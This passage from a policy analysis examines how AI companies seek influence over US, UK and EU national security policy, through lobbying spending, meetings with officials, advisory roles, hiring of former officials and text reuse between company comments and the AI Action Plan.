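The U.S. Code lists 19 exceptions to the definition of a lobbying contact. Some, such as the one for churches, have little to do with AI companies, but others cover the most ordinary ways a technical company communicates with the government. The table applies the rules to a company that wants an export threshold lowered.

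| What the company does | Is it a lobbying contact? |
|---|---|
| Its chief executive argues for the change in testimony to a congressional committee | No |
| It answers a request for information in the Federal Register, writing to the official whom the notice designates | No |
| Its chief scientist argues for the change as a member of a federal advisory committee | No |
| An assistant secretary asks for specific figures on training costs, and it replies in writing | No |
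| The assistant secretary asks the same question, and it replies by telephone | Probably yes |
| It publishes a paper calling for the change | No |
| It emails the assistant secretary, unasked, to argue for the change | Yes |

The exception for advisory committees covers only those subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so an informal council of executives might not qualify. Under the House guidance, an excepted communication still counts toward the spending total as a "lobbying activity" if it supports other communications that are not excepted. For example, a company that answers a request for information, and plans from the start to use the same research in meetings with officials, should include the cost of that research.

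Another exception, for contract work, matters for defence. If a company has a contract to give an agency technical help, the communications that the contract requires are not lobbying contacts, even when they reach covered officials. Guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives adds that the exception doesn't extend to attempts to influence policy or win a new contract. This distinction must be hard to apply in practice, because an engineer who explains to a general what a model can and can't do safely is giving technical help and also shaping what the general thinks the rules should be.

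Some communications that the law exempts from disclosure are public anyway, including published papers, most congressional testimony and many of the comments that agencies receive. These documents are much better evidence than a disclosure because they show what the company wanted and why. The exceptions leave a larger gap when the communication is private, as with a written reply to an official, a contractor's advice or a classified briefing. Much of the contact between AI companies and national security agencies is probably private.

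### Spending since 2023

Despite their faults, the disclosures clearly show that AI companies are lobbying much more. Anthropic reported spending $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, according to AI Directory's summary of a New York Times article. It reported about $1.56 million a year later and $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than five times the figure for early 2025.

The longer record comes from several press counts. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives Anthropic's first-year figure, and the website PowerMap (2026) gives OpenAI's totals up to September 2025. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, from the Norwegian news site Digi.no, reports the Financial Times's half-year figures for 2026. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Bloomberg's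 2025 totals for Nvidia and Meta. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's spending for the latest quarter.

| Company | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $210,000 (2023) | under $3.53m | $3.53m (January–June) |
| OpenAI | $260,000 (2023), $1.76m (2024) | $2.1m (January–September) | $2.22m (January–June) |
| Nvidia | about $0.7m (2024) | $4.9m | $1.25m (April–June) |
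| Meta | – | $26.29m | $5.9m (July–September) |

Anthropic's 2025 entry is an upper limit because Axios reported that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Nvidia's 2024 entry is based on Bloomberg's finding that the company's spending rose sevenfold in 2025.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier. By the same count, the three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025 alone, more than any other company in any industry.

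POGO's totals may be too high. If the third quarter's $7.5 million was 23% more than the second quarter's total, the second quarter's total was about $6.1 million. But The Next Web's second-quarter figures for the three companies ($1.97 million, $1.2 million and $1.25 million) add up to only $4.42 million. Double counting is the most likely explanation. A company with its own lobbyists must include the fees it pays to outside firms in its total, and those firms report the same fees as income, so adding the two counts the fees twice. The Albanian news site 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) puts the same three companies' third-quarter spending at nearly $6 million. Counts of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2025 show a smaller discrepancy of the same kind, with Legis1 giving $1.01 million and the Washington Examiner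 $1.18 million.

If double counting inflated the whole $37 million in the same proportion, the true figure would be about $27 million. The growth rates are more reliable than the totals, because overcounting every quarter by a similar proportion leaves the growth rate roughly unchanged.

The number of people lobbying on AI has also grown. The advocacy group Public Citizen reported that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025 (summarised in Moore 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). This figure counts lobbyists, not the organisations that employ them. It also doesn't measure how much each lobbyist worked on AI, so somebody who raised it in a few meetings about hospital software could count as much as somebody who worked on nothing else.

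Some of the organizations that lobbied on AI were working against the AI companies. Two music industry groups, the Recording Industry Association of America and the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers, want stronger copyright protection. Bloomberg Government found that the first paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 and that the second paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. (The comparison probably covers only outside firms or work on AI, because the same article describes the recording industry's $1 million as rivalling Nvidia, whose full total was $4.9 million.) Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work that year, but that sum reflects how contested AI policy has become rather than how much AI companies spent to get their way.

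### How much of the money went on national security?

A company reports one sum for all its federal lobbying without dividing it by subject, so the disclosures don't show how much it spent on national security. The subjects listed suggest that for some companies the amount would be small. Axios found that in the first quarter of 2026 Meta focused on privacy, encryption and cross-border data flows along with AI, and that both Meta and Google lobbied on children's online safety, copyright, chips and worker training. Microsoft's subjects included tax, software patents and AI in education. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure as well as cybersecurity. Meta's large total is therefore very weak evidence of its part in decisions on export controls or military AI.

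The lobbying topics Anthropic disclosed are more closely related to national security. They included its dispute with the Pentagon, AI and national security, and export controls, but also energy infrastructure and permits. In July, news outlets reported that Anthropic was outspending Nvidia, which was true of total lobbying spending. But if Nvidia spent 80% of its $1.25 million on export controls and Anthropic spent a third of its $1.97 million on them, Nvidia would have spent more on that issue, $1 million compared with about $660,000. These proportions are invented, but the disclosures are consistent with them, and also with Anthropic having spent more than Nvidia on export controls.

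### From spending to influence

The table may not rank companies accurately by influence, and a company whose spending has risen sharply may not have gained any, but spending is still some evidence of influence. Lobbyists cost money, and a company without them will miss chances to explain itself to congressional aides. Research on energy bills reviewed by de Figueiredo and Richter also suggests that lobbying can pay for itself even when it hardly changes a bill's odds of passing.

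But spending also responds to what governments do. Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with close ties to the Trump administration, days after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with strong Trump administration ties*. Other AI companies could also be lobbying in response to government action. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms from the technology, and a company that expects new rules has good reason to hire lobbyists.

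A crude difference-in-differences estimate gives a sense of how much one threat might matter. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's lobbying spending nearly tripled from a year earlier and OpenAI's nearly doubled. If Anthropic's spending would have grown at OpenAI's rate without its dispute with the Pentagon, the dispute accounts for roughly $1 million of Anthropic's $3.53 million. That estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic's spending was already growing faster than OpenAI's before the dispute appeared in its disclosures, rising from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to about $1 million in the third. Anthropic was opening an office and hiring staff in Washington, so some of the increase would have come without the dispute.

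If threats drive spending, comparisons between companies can be badly misleading. For example, one company might face ten hostile proposals, spend $2 million and defeat four of them, while another faces none and spends $200,000. The first company ends up with six policies it opposes and the second with none. A simple correlation would make lobbying look counterproductive, even though the first company may have had a great deal of influence and the second none.

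Nvidia's record seems to point the other way. Its lobbying spending rose sevenfold in 2025, and the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents the reversal as one of the ways the federal government rewarded big spenders. That may be right, but the ban threatened Nvidia's sales and would have made the company spend more whether or not the spending worked. The government also had its own reason to allow the sales, since it asked for 25% in return. And $4.9 million is a modest sum for a decision worth so much. If sums like that could change export policy, it would be hard to explain why every company with a stake in the outcome didn't spend several times as much.

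Low spending is also an unreliable sign of weak influence. Disclosures record what lobbying costs, and some of the most effective kinds may cost almost nothing. A chief executive's half-hour call with the President adds only a small fraction of a salary to the total. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes visits to the White House and flattery of the President as part of the same strategy as record spending. A company with a defence contract may talk to officials every week without those conversations counting as lobbying contacts, and a company whose research everyone in an agency reads may hardly need to contact officials there.

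Lobbying totals leave out election spending. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterms to super PACs, which raise and spend money on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. That is several times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together have spent on lobbying since the start of 2024. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the spending to political divisions within the AI industry, so some of the donations probably offset each other. Election spending most directly affects who sits in Congress, so it matters much more for bills, such as the one that would require Congress to approve certain chip sales to China, than for a licensing decision at the Commerce Department.

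## Does access to officials produce influence?

A company's argument usually has to reach an official before it can change her mind, so contact with officials is more direct evidence of influence than a lobbying budget. Contact is also harder to observe than spending, because lobbying disclosures don't give the dates of meetings and seldom name the executives who attended. To find out whom an AI company met, researchers have to use governments' own records of meetings, or guest lists that officials publish or leak.

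### Meeting records in Washington, London and Brussels

Under President Biden, the White House released visitor logs every month. According to the White House, they covered appointments in the White House and two office buildings in the same complex. The policy was voluntary, and it excluded any record whose release "would threaten national security interests". An AI executive who came to brief the National Security Council on a classified matter might not appear in the logs. The logs never covered visits to the Pentagon or the Commerce Department.

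The White House visitor logs list people rather than meetings. The *Visitor Logs* page eventually held 1,786,410 entries. December 2022 alone had 87,061, compared with 27,938 the month before, presumably because of holiday parties and tours. The entries also contain little about what visitors discussed. Fortune (2024) used the logs to report that Elon Musk had been in the West Wing on 13 September 2023, but it was a White House official who said that he had not met Biden and had discussed AI with technology policy aides. The White House released the log for that visit in late December. A delay of several months was normal, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects government records.

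President Trump's White House does not release visitor logs. The Presidential Records Act shields them until five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump's current term means early 2034, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House will not release visitor logs* (2025). A freedom of information request would not produce them sooner. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sued for logs from Trump's first term, and in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover them. Even complete logs would be easy to evade. Government Technology quotes a watchdog group's complaint that Obama's officials could keep a lobbyist out of the logs by meeting in a nearby coffee shop or talking by phone.

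British ministers publish their meetings every quarter, with the date, the organisation and a few words about the purpose. The Cabinet Office (2026) released its ministers' meetings for January to March on 25 June. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) notes that ministers need not report emails, WhatsApp messages or impromptu calls, and that special advisers need not report any contact with lobbyists. The Prime Minister's business adviser reportedly held 16 undisclosed meetings with large US technology companies. Freedom of information law sometimes fills the gaps, as when a campaign group used it to obtain WhatsApp messages in which the software company Palantir lobbied a health minister.

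Since 2014, the European Commission has required commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of departments to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and in 2025 it extended the requirement to all its managers. Those managers include some of the career officials who do technical work, whom the American and British records mostly leave out. But the EU treaties leave national security to member states, so a company that wants to influence a European army's use of AI has little reason to meet Commission officials.

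| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House under Biden | Visitor, date, person visited | Phone calls, meetings elsewhere, visits withheld for national security | Several months |
| White House under Trump | Nothing | Everything | Until about 2034 |
| UK ministers | Minister, date, organisation, brief purpose | Emails, messages, impromptu calls, special advisers' meetings | About three months |
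| European Commission | Official, date, organisation, subject | Contact with staff below manager level, unplanned conversations | About two weeks |

Counts based on these records are easy to misread. *The List*, by the Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group that campaigns against online censorship, counts 62 meetings between OpenAI and the Biden administration, including six attended by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, also found six visits by Altman, starting in January 2023. The advocacy group does not explain whether it counts three employees who arrived together as one meeting or three. Without similar counts for Anthropic or Nvidia, readers can't tell from the total whether OpenAI had unusual access.

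Transparency International UK found 42 AI-related lobbying contacts with ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022, and almost 500 in 2025. The count covers anyone who lobbied about AI, including organisations that don't develop it. Some of the growth may also come from relabelling, if officials now record meetings as "AI" that they would once have described as "digital policy". Contacts with the UK government were concentrated in the Treasury and the departments for science, business and culture, and not in the Ministry of Defence. Either AI companies rarely lobby defence ministers, or they do it through contacts that the releases don't capture.

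### What a guest list can prove

A dated guest list shows when a company had an opportunity to make its case, and sometimes the date alone shows that a meeting could not have influenced a decision. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) describes a meeting on 18 December 2025 between 24 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, and officials led by the Energy Secretary. They discussed the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme to bring AI into government science. Trump had signed the order creating the programme a month earlier, so the meeting cannot have affected its text. The companies may have helped to shape the text in earlier conversations. They may also have influenced how the Energy Department carried out the order, since all 24 signed memorandums of understanding with the administration.

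It is harder to find out what people said at a meeting, even when the government publicises it. After Trump's dinner for technology leaders on 4 September 2025, the White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025) quoted nine of the guests. Eight thanked or praised Trump or his administration. The ninth, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, talked about how much his company was investing. None of the guests asked for a change in policy in the published remarks, but if the White House wanted the dinner to look friendly, it would probably not have published a complaint about a policy such as export licences.

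Reporters had to obtain the guest list for the White House lunch of 29 September 2026 themselves. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) lists 31 confirmed guests, including the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force days later. If the lunch lasted two hours and everyone spoke for the same time, each guest had less than four minutes. Anthropic and Nvidia have taken opposite sides on chip exports and both attended, so attendance can't explain why either company later got its way, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang has also met Trump separately about chip sales.

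Campaigners often cite a meeting or letter that preceded a decision the company wanted as evidence of influence. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, does this in a profile of Altman. He attended a donor dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's private club, in March 2025, which White House logs would not have covered. OpenAI wrote to the administration in support of overriding state AI laws, and in December Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge "burdensome" ones. As in the invented chip example, the same events would have occurred if Trump had already made up his mind.

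### Meetings that officials ask for

Officials also ask executives to meet because the government wants something from them. *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House in April 2026 while the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos, the company's new model. Someone counting meetings would record this as access for Anthropic, although the government wanted something from the company. None of the official records in the table shows who asked for a meeting.

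A company can gain bargaining power when governments want its technology, but not always enough to block a decision it opposes. By mid-June, US authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to Mythos and another model, Fable, over national security concerns. Before the suspension, the EU had been trying to get Mythos for its cybersecurity agency. On 17 June, Amodei was in Evian with the G7 leaders when the European Commission's president called for close cooperation with the United States on AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also went to the summit. Amodei therefore had access to several heads of government shortly after one of their governments had overruled his company. His earlier meetings evidently didn't prevent the suspension. They might have made it shorter or narrower, but attendance records can't show whether they did.

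An invitation to comment on a draft gives a company a better chance to influence policy than a dinner does, because there is a text to change. *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*, by Schwartz and Palazzolo, reports that in August 2026 the White House invited staff from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to review its AI framework. A researcher could compare drafts from before and after the review to see what changed, and check notes of the meeting for who had asked for it. Outsiders are unlikely to see the drafts or the notes soon. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration withheld key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

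Officials can also use a meeting to obtain concessions. Trump said executives had signed a voluntary accord at the September lunch. If they agreed to terms they would have refused in private, the government influenced the companies. Researchers can't tell from the guest list which side influenced the other.

### Advisory seats, commissions and jobs

Some executives advise the government formally. In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security appointed 22 people to an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. Board members can meet officials repeatedly and comment on the department's plans, and a board leaves better evidence than a dinner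 does. In November 2024, the department published a framework of voluntary responsibilities that it had developed with the board. Researchers can compare this framework with what each member had asked for. But the board's influence probably didn't last, because the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees when Trump returned to office two months later.

In June 2025, the US Army gave four technology executives part-time commissions as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. The Army wanted their advice on adopting new technology. Lobbying law exempts public officials acting in an official capacity, so an officer who recommends more use of AI while on duty is probably not making a lobbying contact, even if his employer sells AI. A disinterested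 expert might also have made the same recommendation.

Far more people move between government and the AI industry than work in both at once. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists over 100 former senior Biden administration staff who have gone to work in the AI industry, which it defines broadly to include consulting firms and investors. The count has no comparison group, such as officials who joined banks or drug companies, so it can't show whether AI companies hire unusually many former officials.

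Several officials have moved from national security posts to AI companies. The Revolving Door Project names Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Pentagon official for special operations, who now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Sasha Baker, who served at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, works on national security policy at OpenAI. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology and national security at the council, according to The Daily Beast. In Britain, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took what a parliamentary committee's chair called a "global lobbying role" with Anthropic. Clifford planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the committee's chair called this a clear conflict of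 interest and asked the government what safeguards it had put in place.

People also move between companies and government. David Sacks came from the investment firm Craft Ventures to run AI policy in Trump's White House, and had returned to the firm by the September lunch. The Daily Caller News Foundation notes that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had previously served on a Microsoft advisory council. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI early in his career and later led AI safety work at CAISI, the government centre that tests new models. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board while remaining a technical adviser to a government safety office, according to Financial News (2026).

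Officials who share a former employer's views are a difficult case for the definition of influence, and a list of job changes can't distinguish those who give the company influence from those who don't. Suppose an official who used to work at an AI company favours tight export controls, as the company does. If she formed that view before the company hired her, or would have formed it anywhere, the company hasn't influenced policy through her. But if the company lobbied for her appointment, or if she calls her old colleagues before each decision and follows their advice, it may have had a great deal of influence.

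### Experiments and statistics on access

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) provides the best evidence on what gets people into a meeting. In the summer of 2013, a liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of the members had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and picked one at random from each group. The email to that office described the visitors as campaign donors, while the emails to the other two described them only as constituents.

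Donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 12.5% of offices (8 of 64), compared with 2.4% (3 of 127) for constituents. With so few of these meetings, the exact ratio is uncertain, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Donors and constituents were about equally likely to get any meeting at all (48% and 43%), so donor status mainly affected the seniority of the person they met.

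The experiment can't show what the extra access achieved. Only nine legislators signed up to support the bill during the study, the same proportion in each group, and Kalla and Broockman say this reveals little about policy. The results also apply better to Congress than to the agencies. Engineers who set chip thresholds don't raise campaign money, though their political superiors serve a president whose party does. The head of a frontier AI company can also probably get a meeting without donating.

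Personal connections also have a market price. The published version of *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) finds that lobbyists' revenue falls by 24% when their former boss leaves the Senate, rather than the 23% given earlier. *The Power of K Street*, by the same researchers, puts the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist and finds that it lasts at least three years. A senator's retirement doesn't change what a former aide knows about tax law or how committees work. The aide loses only the connection, so the sudden drop in revenue measures what clients were paying for it. Connections to senior senators were worth more.

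These findings suggest that the benefit of hiring former officials depends on who later holds power. The practice went badly for Anthropic at first, because its hiring of several former Biden staff annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. Later that year, the company nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job.

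Some of this activity does not appear in the lobbying register. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that lobbying firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10–20% when former congressional officials joined them without registering as lobbyists.

Studies of what former officials achieve disagree, partly because they measure different things. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* traced the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms. Firms became more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. Emery and Faccio attribute this to the recruits' knowledge. AI companies that sell to the Pentagon could benefit in the same way, but a company can win a contract because it understands the application process, without any change in policy.

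In *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, Dwidar and Thomas found that employing former officials had no detectable effect on policy. They collected 1,849 comments that 50 interest groups had submitted on proposed federal rules between 2000 and 2016, and measured how much of each comment's wording appeared in the final rule. They also looked up the careers of the groups' 749 lobbyists and found that about 56% had worked for the federal government, although the lobbyists' disclosure forms would have identified only 23%. Groups that employed more former officials were no more successful in statistical models covering 610 cases, which adjusted for factors such as the group's revenue and the length of the comment. Former agency officials, who should know most about how rules get written, made no detectable difference either.

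Dwidar and Thomas conclude that hiring former officials has "no bearing" on success, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Only 49 of the lobbyists had worked for a federal agency, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Dwidar and Thomas also suggest that former officials may be most useful before an agency proposes a rule, in off-the-record conversations that leave a client with less to ask for once public comments open. That possibility matters more for export controls than for most regulation because the Commerce Department doesn't have to invite comments on them, so those early conversations may be the only ones.

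## Can matching text show that officials drew on company documents?

Outsiders can compare a company's written request with a policy, which they can't do with a phone call. If a company's proposal and a government's plan share a long, unusual passage, officials probably took it from the company, or both took it from somewhere else. Researchers call this text reuse and usually search for it with software. Matching text is better evidence of influence than a meeting because it concerns what the policy contains. But officials who have already made a decision may borrow a company's wording to explain it.

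### Comparing sequences, passages and vocabulary

The simplest method cuts each document into overlapping sequences of n words and counts the sequences that occur in both. If C is the set of sequences in the company's document and G is the set in the government's:

overlap = |C ∩ G| / |G|

The result is the share of the government's sequences that also appear in the company's document, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

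Suppose a company writes in March that "the government should require chip makers to verify the location of advanced chips". In July, a department writes that "agencies should require chip makers to verify the location of exported chips". With n = 3, the department's twelve words form ten three-word sequences, from "agencies should require" to "of exported chips". Seven of these also occur in the company's sentence, so the overlap is 0.7.

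The result depends heavily on n. The two sentences share at most nine words in a row, so with ten-word sequences the overlap falls to zero. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study of Congress that compared two bills only if they shared at least five ten-word sequences. That filter suits a search for passages copied whole, but it would miss the chip sentences. Short sequences produce false matches, because phrases like "in order to" are so common.

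Local alignment handles small changes better. Linder and colleagues used an algorithm developed in molecular biology to match genetic sequences. The software awards points for each matching word, deducts points for mismatches and gaps, and looks for the pair of passages with the highest total. Suppose a match earns 2 points and a mismatch or gap loses 1. The nine shared words in the chip example earn 18 points. Continuing past the mismatch between "advanced" and "exported" loses 1 point but gains 2 for "chips", so the total rises to 19. Extending the passage backwards to "government" and "agencies" would only lose a point, so the match begins at "should".

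Linder and colleagues applied this method to about 500,000 bills from US state legislatures. They tested how well its scores predicted which pairs belonged to the same table, using 1,000 bills that a non-partisan body had sorted into tables by subject. Pairs with high scores usually belonged to the same table, but the method missed most of the pairs that shared one. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, alignment scored 0.17, a simple comparison of vocabulary 0.15, and guessing 0.06. A lack of matching text is therefore weak evidence that two documents propose different things.

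An official who rewrites a company's proposal in her own words may escape both methods. To catch paraphrase, researchers turn each document into a list of numbers, or vector, that records how often each word appears and gives extra weight to rare words. They then compare the vectors a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity based on word counts equals 1 if two documents use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no words. Latent semantic analysis refines this by treating words as related if they tend to appear in the same documents, so "semiconductor" in one text can partly match "chip" in another.

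Text-similarity scores detect a shared topic more reliably than a shared position. Letters for and against a lower chip threshold would use nearly the same words, and both would resemble the rule that followed.

### Boilerplate and common sources

Much of the wording that official documents share has nothing to do with policy. Linder and colleagues give the example of a New Jersey bill on health insurers and optometrists, which opens with the standard formula for enacting a law. That formula alone could match it to New York or New Mexico bills on any subject.

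To reduce this problem, they compared each matching passage with 1,000 other matching passages chosen at random. If S is the original score and c is the passage's average cosine similarity to the random sample:

adjusted score = S × (1 − c)

If the chip passage had an average similarity of 0.1, its score would fall only from 19 to 17.1. For a passage of routine legal wording with an average similarity of 0.6, the score would fall from 19 to 7.6.

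Common sources are harder to remove, because distinctive wording may still not come from the company. In January 2025, Trump signed an order promising to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Weeks later, Anthropic (2025) opened a letter to the White House by supporting its effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance and leadership" in AI. Here the company was following the government, but software that detects paraphrase would still flag the resemblance, and would flag it again if a later government plan returned to the theme. A researcher who wants to know what officials took from companies must first remove whatever the companies took from officials, and anything both took from a statute or a well-known report.

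### Leaked model bills

The strongest findings about text reuse come from cases where researchers have the original drafts. For *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin (2015) collected nearly 1,000 leaked model bills from a leading business lobbying group and all state legislation introduced or enacted between 1995 and 2013. They used software trained on labelled examples to find state bills that shared either the wording or the concepts of the model bills.

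They estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 bills from the group's proposals, about 0.8% of all bills introduced, and that 1,573 of these became law, about 0.7% of all bills enacted. The derived bills therefore passed at about the same rate as other bills, or slightly less often.

The researchers had the group's own drafts, so this is good evidence that business supplied the text of many state laws, but it is weaker evidence about what the states would have done otherwise. A legislator who wanted to cut business taxes might have written her own bill if the group hadn't given her one, in which case the group influenced little more than the wording. The effect was probably larger where legislators couldn't easily have written their own bills. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin found that bills derived from the group's drafts were more common in legislatures with few staff, short sessions or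 part-time members. If the same is true of AI, officials in a small, new office are more likely to copy a company's draft than officials who have their own engineers and lawyers.

### When a company pays for a second voice

Text can also reveal links between commenters who seem independent. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied large US companies whose charitable foundations donate to non-profits. They combined tax records of the donations with comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Their data covered 892 companies that had commented and 11,002 non-profits that had commented and received corporate grants.

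In one example from Bertrand and colleagues, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes affordable housing and credit for poor families. In 2011, both organisations told regulators that a proposed mortgage rule would shut people out of home ownership. Bertrand and colleagues do not accuse either of deception, and the two may simply have held the same view.

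More generally, in the year a company donated to a non-profit or the year after, the non-profit was 76% more likely than was normal for that pair to comment on the same rule as the company. Using latent semantic analysis, Bertrand and colleagues found that the two sets of comments also became more alike after a donation, by about 6% of a standard deviation. The change is small, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. They also checked whether the non-profits were using the same words to oppose their donors, and found no sign of it.

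The result most relevant to influence is that when a company's recent grantees had commented on the same rule as the company, the explanation the agency published with its final rule was closer to the company's own comment by 16% of a standard deviation. In those cases, agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company about 33% more often.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two interpretations. Donations may buy changes in what non-profits say, or they may pay for sympathetic non-profits to say what they already believe. In either case, officials who don't know about the money will overestimate how much independent support there is. Alternatively, companies that donate may also lobby in private, and that lobbying may explain the agency's response. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for lobbying spending, but disclosures miss much of what companies do. And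 since agencies often discuss arguments that they go on to reject, a resemblance between a company's comments and the agency's explanation is better evidence that the agency considered the comments than that it changed the rule because of them.

Researchers studying AI policy need to check who funds whom before counting supporters. If a company and five think tanks all ask for tighter chip controls, and the company funds three of the think tanks, a researcher can safely count only three independent requests, one from the company and the think tanks it funds and two from the others. Even a careful check would miss some links. Bertrand and colleagues could trace gifts from corporate foundations, but not direct gifts from companies or their executives.

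### The AI Action Plan and its 10,068 replies

The best opportunity to apply these methods to AI came in 2025. On 6 February, the White House issued a request for information, asking the public what a national AI plan should contain. It published 10,068 replies in April and *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. The plan has no legal force, but it recommends a long list of actions to federal agencies, many of them on national security.

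Researchers have compared these documents in several ways, none of which tests influence. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 replies closely and used a language model to sort the full set by type of sender and general outlook on AI. They found that companies agreed on American leadership and light regulation but disagreed on much else. For example, Meta opposed export controls on open model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, released for anyone to download), while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on the weights of some powerful models. Carvão and colleagues finished in June, before the plan existed, so they could compare the replies only with one another.

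Their labels are also too broad to identify a company's influence. They set the software to label a reply as hawkish on national security if it emphasised American leadership in global competition, as most large technology companies' replies did. When they tried two language models on the task, both gave the sender's outlook the same label about 85% of the time.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to turn the replies into a database of 4,784 recommendations. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that about 93% of the replies came from individuals, and that most of these replies were very short. IFP identified 721 replies from organisations. Frontier AI developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, while think tanks concentrated on security and export controls. The database shows how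 common a request was, which is needed to judge a match, but IFP released it in April, before the plan was published, so it doesn't show which requests the plan adopted.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the finished plan with 755 replies from organisations. It found agreement on training workers, building data centres and power supplies, and cooperation between government and industry. The plan also gave priority to some subjects that few organisations had raised, such as "woke AI". It left out copyright, although nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who replied had complained about it. The number of people asking for something evidently did not determine whether the plan included it.

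IAPP sorts the plan's contents into ideas that match the comments and ideas that seem to come from the administration itself. This is a reasonable description of the plan, but it can't show whether officials took a matching idea from the comments or reached it independently.

### Four security requests

The table covers four national security subjects from the plan. The named requests come mainly from replies that Carvão and colleagues quote. IFP's counts include all recommendations on a subject, including conflicting ones, and one recommendation can fall under several subjects.

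| Subject | Who asked for what | IFP's count | What the plan recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Anthropic: tighter controls and agreements with countries at high risk of smuggling. US Chamber of Commerce: targeted controls. Some replies: location checks on chips | 194 | Location checks on advanced chips, among other measures |
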